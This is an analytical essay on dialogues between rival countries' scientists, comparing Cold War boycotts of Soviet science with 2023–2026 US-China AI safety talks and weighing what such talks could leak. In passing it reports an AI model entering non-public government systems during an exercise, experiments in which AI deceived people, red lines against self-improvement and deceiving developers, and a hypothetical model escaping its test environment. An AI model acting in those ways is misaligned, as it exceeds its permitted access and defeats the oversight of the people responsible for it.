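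Soviet leaders paid close attention to Sakharov's foreign support. In August 1980 the head of the KGB told the Central Committee that Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, was acting on instructions from American intelligence, as The Moscow Times reported in *KGB Files Say Sakharov Puppet of West*. Support from abroad may have protected the couple from harsher treatment but also fed the belief that they were foreign agents.

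Threatening to withdraw may have worked better than withdrawing. In 1973, when the Soviet press was attacking Sakharov, an outcry from Western politicians and scientists dampened the campaign at least for a while, according to Time's *Soviet Union*. The Soviet government still hoped for economic cooperation with the West, which it could lose. By early 1980 relations were so bad that a few cancelled symposia can hardly have mattered to the government.

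A better argument for the boycott is that the people it was supposed to help wanted it. The chairman of SOS said that Sakharov, Bonner, Orlov and dozens of others approved. After his release, Orlov supported a similar boycott of Chinese government meetings on behalf of the dissident Fang Lizhi, as Mervis reports in *Scientists, Backing Fang Lizhi, Boycott Chinese Meetings*. But Alfred Ramani, a French physicist, reported that refuseniks opposed a total and unconditional boycott, and Rhéaume says Sakharov did too.

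Sakharov's name had also become a source of legitimacy, and people could easily claim his approval while he was cut off in Gorky. *What Would Sakharov Say?* (Rubinson, 2024) describes a 1984 conference at Stanford's conservative Hoover Institution, where an institute named after Sakharov announced a plan to promote democracy in the Soviet Union. Sidney Drell, an American physicist and friend of Sakharov's, objected that people with a political agenda were using his name, and resigned from the institute's advisory board. But Sakharov's friends could misjudge his views just as his opponents could. Three years later, Drell tried to talk him out of comparing himself to Edward Teller, the American champion of nuclear weapons, whom Drell's circle despised. Sakharov went on praising Teller.

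### The price of staying away

By the mid-1980s the council of the American academy had realised that its channels to the Soviet Academy had "atrophied". The protest had been meant to get the Soviet Academy to help persecuted scientists, and the council no longer had any realistic hope of that. In 1985, after considerable internal debate, it restored a broad programme of cooperation while Sakharov was still in Gorky.

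Renewed contact did not achieve much at first either. The Soviet Academy began to answer private appeals, but it would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists. In 1988 its president acknowledged that many scientists had suffered inappropriate treatment, at a press conference with his American counterpart. The National Research Council, whose parent body is the American academy, makes only the modest claim that this was probably the most significant direct result of the academy's stand on human rights. By 1988 thousands of refuseniks a year were already getting permission to leave.

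The exemption for arms control kept one channel open but somewhat weakened the protest. The American academy set up a committee for such talks in May 1980, months after the suspension. The Soviet Academy told the party leadership that an American official saw the talks as a way to restore the meetings the Americans had suspended. In December the Central Committee's secretariat approved preliminary talks and ordered the Academy to submit its delegates and their instructions for approval, according to a top-secret resolution in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). So Moscow could see how much the Americans still wanted to talk, and it controlled its delegation much as it had in 1958. The two academies' committees nevertheless met about 30 times over the next two decades.

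Sakharov's own ranking of the issues supports the exemption. If disarmament had absolute priority, protesting by cancelling a laser conference sacrificed less than protesting by cancelling talks about nuclear war. The harm of meeting is therefore more likely to outweigh the benefit at a prestigious scientific congress than at a small, private meeting about a shared danger.

In 1981 Victor Weisskopf gave another reason for Americans not to break contact with Soviet scientists. He considered them among the best people in Soviet society, and thought they shared basic Western values and might influence their country's future. He wanted Americans to attend joint meetings and encourage their Soviet colleagues to protest. Georges Charpak, a physicist at CERN, credited some Soviet scientists with stopping an attempt to expel Sakharov from the Soviet Academy. FAS, which feared an expulsion in March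 1980, tried to help by publishing a poll of 1,280 members of the American academy.

Charpak thought Western scientists should accept invitations to Soviet congresses and use the platform to protest. If enough of them did this, he thought, it would have more effect than some of them staying away. When he and his colleagues invited Soviet physicists to give plenary talks at their own congresses, they chose only those who had done exceptional work. The Soviet authorities often refused these physicists visas and offered somebody else. The organisers turned down the substitute and used the hour set aside for the talk to discuss human rights in the Soviet Union.

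## What AI safety dialogues exist between the United States and China, and what have they produced?

American and Chinese experts have kept discussing AI through years of export controls and trade disputes, much as American and Soviet scientists kept discussing arms control during the boycotts of the 1980s. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. Among the best known are one for scientists who think people could lose control of advanced AI and one for security specialists who want to keep AI from starting or worsening a war between the two countries.

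### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president who had moved to Tsinghua, convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series with local hosts. In their first statement, the participants asked governments to make developers register their most capable models, and asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

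The second meeting, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific text. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, named five "red lines". They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or be able to mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

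In Venice that September, the participants proposed that states prepare together for AI emergencies and that developers show their systems are safe. They also wanted research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about its AI. In Shanghai in July 2025, they pointed to experiments in which AI systems had deceived people and again asked for red lines that outsiders could check.

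These texts are unusually concrete for statements that both Chinese and Western scientists signed, and the first appeared before the two governments held any formal talks on AI. But the signatories could not make commitments on behalf of a government or, with few exceptions, a company. It is also hard to tell when a system has begun to seek undue power, or to prove that a rival's system hasn't. The scientists seem to have recognised this, since they soon turned to verification.

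### The security dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run the other dialogue since 2019. Early participants included John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. It therefore has more former officials and fewer AI researchers than the scientists' series.

Two of its American members, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, looked back on seven years of meetings in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Both had served in the Obama White House. They recorded the podcast at a UN conference where Edelman had just shared a stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. Edelman said serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so outsiders can work through an idea first. The governments can then adopt the idea or walk away with "total deniability".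 In 1965, Weinberg valued Pugwash for much the same reason.

Hass described progress as "very jagged", with occasional jumps and some meetings that seemed to get nowhere. Edelman had heard Chinese colleagues worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and about technology moving too fast for Beijing to keep up. The second worry struck him as important because he hadn't expected to hear it from the Chinese, though Americans say the same about their own government all the time.

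Neither man named a government decision that the dialogue had changed. They were also Brookings scholars assessing a Brookings project, so the podcast is better evidence of what the participants discuss than of what they have achieved.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because of this mismatch. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, saying the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Both explanations are probably right, since a government that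 expects a political meeting will send politicians and diplomats.

Six months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the clearest official result up to that point, but a modest one. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. The negotiators had settled when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. The statement was still worth making because each government could now quote the other's words back to it. However, it provided no way to check what either military had built into its command systems.

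That same month, a group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The network did not include China, so American and Chinese government testers had no regular forum for comparing methods.

### Three summits in 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems.

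Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and China's foreign ministry confirmed they would hold an intergovernmental dialogue. But before the next summit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI.

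Economic officials took up the subject in September. The Americans wanted to discuss how to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and their officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had strayed into trade, and trade negotiators now led the dialogue. This gave AI safety powerful sponsors but also made it easier to trade against tariffs or chips.

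Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed on the new term.

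On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the same day that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

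Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent told an American television channel afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, but he then referred only to "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule about every military decision would affect air defence systems that have to react within seconds, while a rule about major operations might require little more than a commander's signature. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

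It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting of experts. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The incident channel

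The planned channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Each government would use it to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its AI models, so that neither mistook an accident for an attack. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could still mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

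A June 2026 case shows why the criteria are difficult. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely want to know, but an American official might hesitate to report a minor intrusion that the Chinese had not noticed. The company would also have to tell its own government first. A hotline between leaders doesn't solve that problem, because the first people to know about an AI incident will often be engineers at a private firm.

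Outside experts disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans expect too much of governments that do not trust each other. They propose that specialists regularly compare tests and safeguards without negotiating, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

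Parallel action is the most realistic place to start, since neither government has to believe the other's promises. But it can only produce safeguards that each country would accept anyway. If safety requires a company to give up an advantage over its foreign rivals, its government will want to know that the rivals are doing the same, which exchanging information cannot establish.

### Did the unofficial talks influence the official ones?

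Several ideas came up in unofficial meetings before governments discussed them. The scientists in Venice asked for joint emergency preparations two years before the governments planned an incident channel, and the red lines from their Beijing meeting covered the cyberattacks and weapons that officials now discuss. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and war for five years when Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement.

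But these similarities don't show that officials got the ideas from the scientists. An emergency line is an obvious proposal for anyone who remembers the Cold War, and Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 gave both governments an urgent reason to talk about cyberattacks. Historians of the ABM Treaty can at least name Soviet scientists who changed their minds and had ties to the leadership, but no comparable evidence has emerged yet for AI. It may emerge later, though the deniability that Edelman praised gives officials little reason to record where an idea came from.

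The unofficial dialogues have more plausibly produced people experienced in talking with China. Hass and Edelman know their Chinese counterparts and have spent years learning which subjects get a response. They could warn an official not to repeat the mistakes of Geneva, as Hass did in the podcast. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the Trump administration took the advice.

Supporters of official safety talks also argue that they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) attributes this view to former American officials. The argument is a sensible one to make to American sceptics, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it is unlikely to encourage them to let their best engineers speak freely.

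### Who can take part

Both governments restrict the people who might attend these dialogues. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, whom they had met. Topchiev worked under similar rules, but he led an official delegation, whereas the Chinese rules applied to people at private companies.

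The United States has restricted Chinese researchers in other ways. A presidential proclamation in 2020 barred entry to graduate students and researchers whom officials linked to China's military technology programmes. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the scientists' meeting a year earlier, on its Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. The listing still allows conversation with the academy's staff, but it gives American companies and universities a reason to consult their lawyers before sending anyone to a meeting there, and cautious lawyers may well advise against going.

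The US government also controls access to some AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. It soon lifted the controls on Fable but, as of July, still limited Mythos to approved American users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. American and Chinese specialists therefore could not test a model like Mythos together, though they could discuss how to test one.

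These rules probably explain some of the guest lists and locations. In its first two years, the scientists' series met in England, China and Italy, but not in the United States. Professors and former officials can attend more easily than engineers who owe their employers confidentiality or hold jobs their government considers sensitive. As a result, the people who attend may know less about the newest systems than the engineers who don't.

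### How AI differs from the bomb

Pugwash scientists could reach the people who controlled nuclear weapons, as Topchiev did when he took Szilard's proposal to Kurchatov. Private companies have built the most advanced AI, with help from universities, so neither government has the control over it that governments had over the bomb. Edelman warned in the Brookings podcast that "intergovernmental" talks generally leave companies out. For AI, that excludes the people who know the most. Inviting only American companies would not be enough, because a Chinese firm may also have information that its government lacks.

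AI researchers also publish much more than weapon designers did. In the 1950s, a Western physicist who wanted to know how Soviet colleagues thought about the bomb had few ways to find out except by asking them. Chinese developers, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, release almost all their models openly, so an American can download and test one without meeting anybody. AI dialogues are therefore more useful for learning what papers don't contain, such as what officials fear and how they would respond to an accident, than for learning how the other country's published systems work. However, American companies keep their strongest models closed, so the Chinese have more to learn than the Americans do from private conversations about the best systems.

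There is less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons. Pugwash scientists argued about inspections and whose policy was to blame, but none doubted that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities. The scientists in the AI series worry mainly about systems escaping human control. The American officials preparing for the September talks wanted to discuss cyberattacks, and Bessent has spoken mostly of misuse by non-state groups and of misunderstandings between governments.

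The two leaders also disagree about remedies. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had already said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. American scientists took much of the 1960s to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, even though both groups agreed about what a nuclear war would do. AI scientists have to convince their governments of the danger as well as the remedy. Cyberattacks and terrorism are easier for the official talks to address, because they threaten both countries whether or not anyone loses control of an AI system.

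## What could an AI safety dialogue give away?

Cyberattacks and terrorism may be the easiest AI dangers for the United States and China to discuss, but they are also the ones most closely tied to each country's secrets. Scientists who compare how well their models break into computers have to reveal something about the models, and they may also reveal something about the computers.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warned organisers that participants might accidentally spread insights about how to build more powerful AI. Fear of this might lead institutions to stop sending people. The leaked insights could also speed up progress everywhere, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. The more groups that can build such systems, the harder it becomes to agree on safety, and the more likely one of them is to be reckless. They added that some people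 have legitimate reasons to want wider access to AI, such as fear of too much power in too few hands.

If the scientists in these dialogues are right about the danger of AI, a leak that speeds up the whole field hurts both countries, including the one that catches up. The risk therefore depends largely on which subjects the participants discuss.

### Four risks in four areas

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to separate the safer subjects from the riskier ones. It covers four risks. Joint safety work might make AI more powerful for everyone, which a country that wanted those gains for itself would dislike. It might help the rival more, shrinking a leader's advantage. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an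 AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure would need to know that infrastructure well. Finally, it might let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

They then rate each risk in four areas of research:

| Area | Makes AI more powerful for everyone | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
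| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification scores well because it is meant to check a claim about a system, not to improve it. The partners can also agree beforehand what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it, or a partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Publishing the tools' code and paying people to find flaws in it would make this harder to hide.

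Protocols are written procedures, such as the safety frameworks that AI companies publish or a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly contain what everybody already knows.

Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to a jointly owned computer cluster. It is riskier because it has so many uses. A partner could use a cluster built for safety research to develop something dangerous, although the other partners would be more likely to notice because the cluster is shared. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They measure models without improving them, but some require specialist knowledge that governments guard.

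Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but they don't advise against the other two. None of their ratings is higher than "moderate". The ratings are judgements, and some of the people who made them have a stake in cooperation. Two of the 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, and another is Bengio. The ratings cover cooperation in general, including joint research and shared computers, so scientists who only talk about these subjects will usually give away less than the ratings suggest.

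The rating for protocols seems right for writing a protocol but too low for using one. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without revealing anything. But if a government uses the planned incident channel to report that a model has escaped its test environment, it may have to explain how the model got out and how long it took anyone to notice, which would show its rival where a company's monitoring is weak. A dialogue that only drafts the protocol avoids this problem, but the officials who later use the protocol will have to deal with it.

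The low ratings for verification also depend on which claim is being checked. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and a method for checking this probably wouldn't help anybody build a better model. But the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted assurance that no system would improve itself without human approval. To check that, an inspector would have to learn a good deal about what the system can do and how its developer uses it, so the claims that are safest to verify may not be the most important ones for safety.

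### Safety research that makes AI more useful

A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's power that comes as a side effect of safety research. The standard example, which Bucknall and colleagues also use, is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which is not the same as doing what a user wants, so developers ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a second model to predict how much people will like an answer, then adjust the first model until its answers score highly with the second. If people prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests.

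Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, published an influential version of the method in 2017. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Five years later OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same general approach, which OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT, made models safer and much easier to sell.

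A rival seeking a useful product would want the method even if it mostly brought out abilities the models already had, though that question matters for theory.

The method's history also shows how little a dialogue might add to what the other side already knows. Its inventors published it, and when Bucknall and colleagues discuss this side effect, they cite a 2023 paper by a team at Peking University that had developed its own version. By the time Chinese and Western scientists began their AI safety dialogues that October, neither side had anything to hide from the other about the basic method. If one company has discovered a similar technique and not published it, a scientist who explained it in the name of safety would give away something valuable.

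Refusing to cooperate doesn't remove this side effect, because safety research done in a single laboratory can have it too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the prospect of a more dangerous system might be a reason not to do some projects at all.

### Tests that require secrets

An evaluation can give away the dangerous knowledge it tests for. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon from a virus, a government's experts have to write questions that a weapon maker would need to answer, and be able to recognise a correct answer. They should concentrate on the steps that stop most people, since a model that explains only the easy ones adds little danger. The finished test, with its answers, would therefore be a partial guide to making the weapon. Even without the answers, the questions would show which steps the experts consider hardest.

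Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks have a similar problem. A general test can use invented computer systems, but testers need to know where a particular country's power grid is vulnerable to find out whether a model could shut it down. For nuclear weapons, much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. Anthropic has had its models tested by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, because a private company could not write the questions itself.

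A rival can misuse a good test for a dangerous AI ability even if the test contains no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer who wants the ability can use the test scores to measure progress.

Testers also need to know how to get the best performance out of a model, because a weak attempt might make a dangerous model look harmless. This is called elicitation, which here doesn't mean drawing information out of scientists at conferences. Sometimes a few words are enough. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Google researchers published the underlying idea in 2022, but before then someone could have given it away at a dialogue in less than a minute. Expert listeners could have grasped it at once, as they could Rudakov's idea about X-rays and fusion.

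The "minimal to moderate" chance of helping a rival through evaluations is therefore a rough average of very different cases. Comparing tests for biased or false answers, or discussing how to tell whether a model scored well only because it had seen the test questions in training, would probably not help anyone build a weapon. But a tester who described an unpublished way of getting much better performance from a model could give a rival a real advantage.

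### What Anthropic removed from an assessment

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows why it is hard for a scientist to avoid these difficulties by discussing how risky AI has become without saying how anyone built it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because people might have little time to react if AI does most of the work of improving AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

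Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators saw data on how the company trains its models, the computing power it devotes to different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They also interviewed staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published.

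METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz regretted that the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks, or things that might stop the acceleration.

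If that analysis showed where AI had sped up research and which steps still slowed the rest, a competitor could use it to decide where to put its own effort. The analysis would also help an outsider judge how close Anthropic is to AI that improves itself.

Companies have commercial reasons to call information sensitive, and people who have seen only the published version can't tell whether Anthropic removed too much. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on missing evidence, and used it. But much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty.

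Access to the private material made a difference to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic's public report offered much less evidence. The evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

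An American scientist at a dialogue could repeat the estimate that progress had doubled, which Chinese participants can already read. If they asked why they should believe it, the scientist could refer them to METR, which they might not trust, or describe evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A Chinese company would face the same choice. Anthropic's explanation refers to other developers in general, so this problem would exist between American companies even if the United States and China were friends.

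Even the estimate alone may help a rival. A company that doubted that AI could speed up its own research now knows that an evaluator with inside access thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's. Anthropic and METR decided that the public should know anyway.

### Easier ways to learn from a rival

Rivals have many other ways to learn about each other's AI, and some of them work on a scale that no conversation can match.

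The largest published numbers concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

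The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory that September. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and considered this the core of the companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They allegedly also tried to extract the reasoning that models produce before answering, which can be more useful for training than the answer alone.

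These claims come from competitors and from a government that wants to protect them, so they deserve some caution. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they don't say so.

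Other details are more consistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that one case of illicit distillation involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. The large-scale copying almost certainly happened, but it is much less clear how much the Chinese models improved as a result, since a count of exchanges doesn't measure that.

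An open release gives away even more, because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, has the finished model. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had put online for download. Many leading Chinese models are open too, so the United States also gains a great deal from open releases.

Published research has also benefited both countries. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a design called residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, American researchers have worked with Chinese researchers more often than with those from any other foreign country since 2017, though they write most of their safety papers without foreign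 co-authors.

People carry knowledge when they change jobs. Someone who has spent years in a laboratory knows which experiments failed and why, and can show new colleagues how to do things that are hard to explain on paper. The Corson panel worried about this kind of know-how in 1982. Kaiming He left Microsoft's Beijing laboratory for Facebook in the United States in 2016, and Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first head, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

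Finally, some people steal confidential information. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Compared with all this, a few days of discussion among professors looks insignificant. Cold War investigators reached a similar conclusion about scientific meetings. No leak from an AI safety dialogue seems to have become public, although a remark over dinner would be hard to trace.

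But these channels carry different information. Someone who sends a model millions of questions learns a lot about what it does but much less about how its developer trained it. Companies leave their most valuable methods out of their papers. A conversation could supply what is missing, such as why one model is much better than another or that a promising approach has failed. The 151 million exchanges are therefore little help in estimating how much a dialogue could add to what a rival knows about such secrets.

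### The added chance of a leak

The harm from a dialogue depends on how much it raises the chance of a leak. If a rival would probably learn something anyway, the dialogue is responsible for at most part of the loss.

Suppose a rival has a chance *p* of obtaining a secret within a year by other means, and the dialogue has an independent chance *d* of revealing it. The total chance of a leak is then *p* + *d*(1 − *p*). The dialogue adds only *d*(1 − *p*), because it makes no difference if the rival would have learned the secret anyway. The dialogue's expected harm is this added chance multiplied by the harm of a leak.

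The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. In both cases, a leak would do 100 units of harm and the dialogue would bring 2 units of safety benefit. In the first case, professors and former officials discuss evaluations, and many people in the industry know the secret at risk. In the second case, one participant is an engineer who knows an unpublished training method that only a small team uses.

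| | Professors and former officials | An engineer with an unpublished method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak without the dialogue | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the dialogue reveals the secret | 1% | 5% |
| Total chance of a leak | 60.4% | 14.5% |
| Chance added by the dialogue | 0.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Expected cost | 0.4 units | 4.5 units |
| Benefit | 2 units | 2 units |

The first dialogue is worth holding because its benefit is five times its harm. A critic who counted the total chance of a leak, instead of only what the dialogue adds, would put the harm at 60.4 units and cancel it. The second dialogue does more harm than good, even though the total chance of a leak is much lower. The engineer's presence adds noticeably to that chance because few people know the method and outsiders can't easily work it out from the model's answers.

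If the engineer were careful enough to reduce the chance of revealing the method from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 0.9 units and the dialogue would be worthwhile again. With these numbers, the expected loss equals the benefit when the risk is about 2.2 per cent. The engineer might also improve the discussion, but at a 5 per cent risk the benefit would have to more than double to justify the invitation.

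The calculation leaves out how soon a rival would have discovered the method without a leak. A rival that would have found it six months later gains only six months. But six months matter more than they used to if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled.

The harm from a disclosure also depends on whose interests are considered. A company may care mainly about its lead over competitors, while a scientist who fears losing control of AI may worry more about speeding up everyone's development of it. Both countries might benefit from the disclosure of a method for keeping dangerous systems from escaping, much as the United States benefited from telling Moscow about locks on nuclear weapons.

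### What Chinese participants could reveal

Chinese participants could also reveal valuable information, though probably of a different kind. Guest and colleagues expected them to have closer connections to their government than the Americans would, citing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which gets money from the central government and the city. A scientist from such an institution may know something about what officials are planning, while an engineer at an American company is more likely to know about training methods that the US government doesn't have.

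Washington would very much like to know how much computing power Chinese companies have. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China in order to slow its AI development. An engineer who mentioned how many restricted chips a company owned, or how well it was managing with Chinese ones, would help American officials judge whether the restrictions work and where to tighten them.

Even a remark about training costs could be useful intelligence. DeepSeek said one training effort cost $5.6 million, a figure that the NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. A DeepSeek engineer who confirmed the omission over lunch would give the Americans information about the company's efficiency and evidence that might support sanctions.

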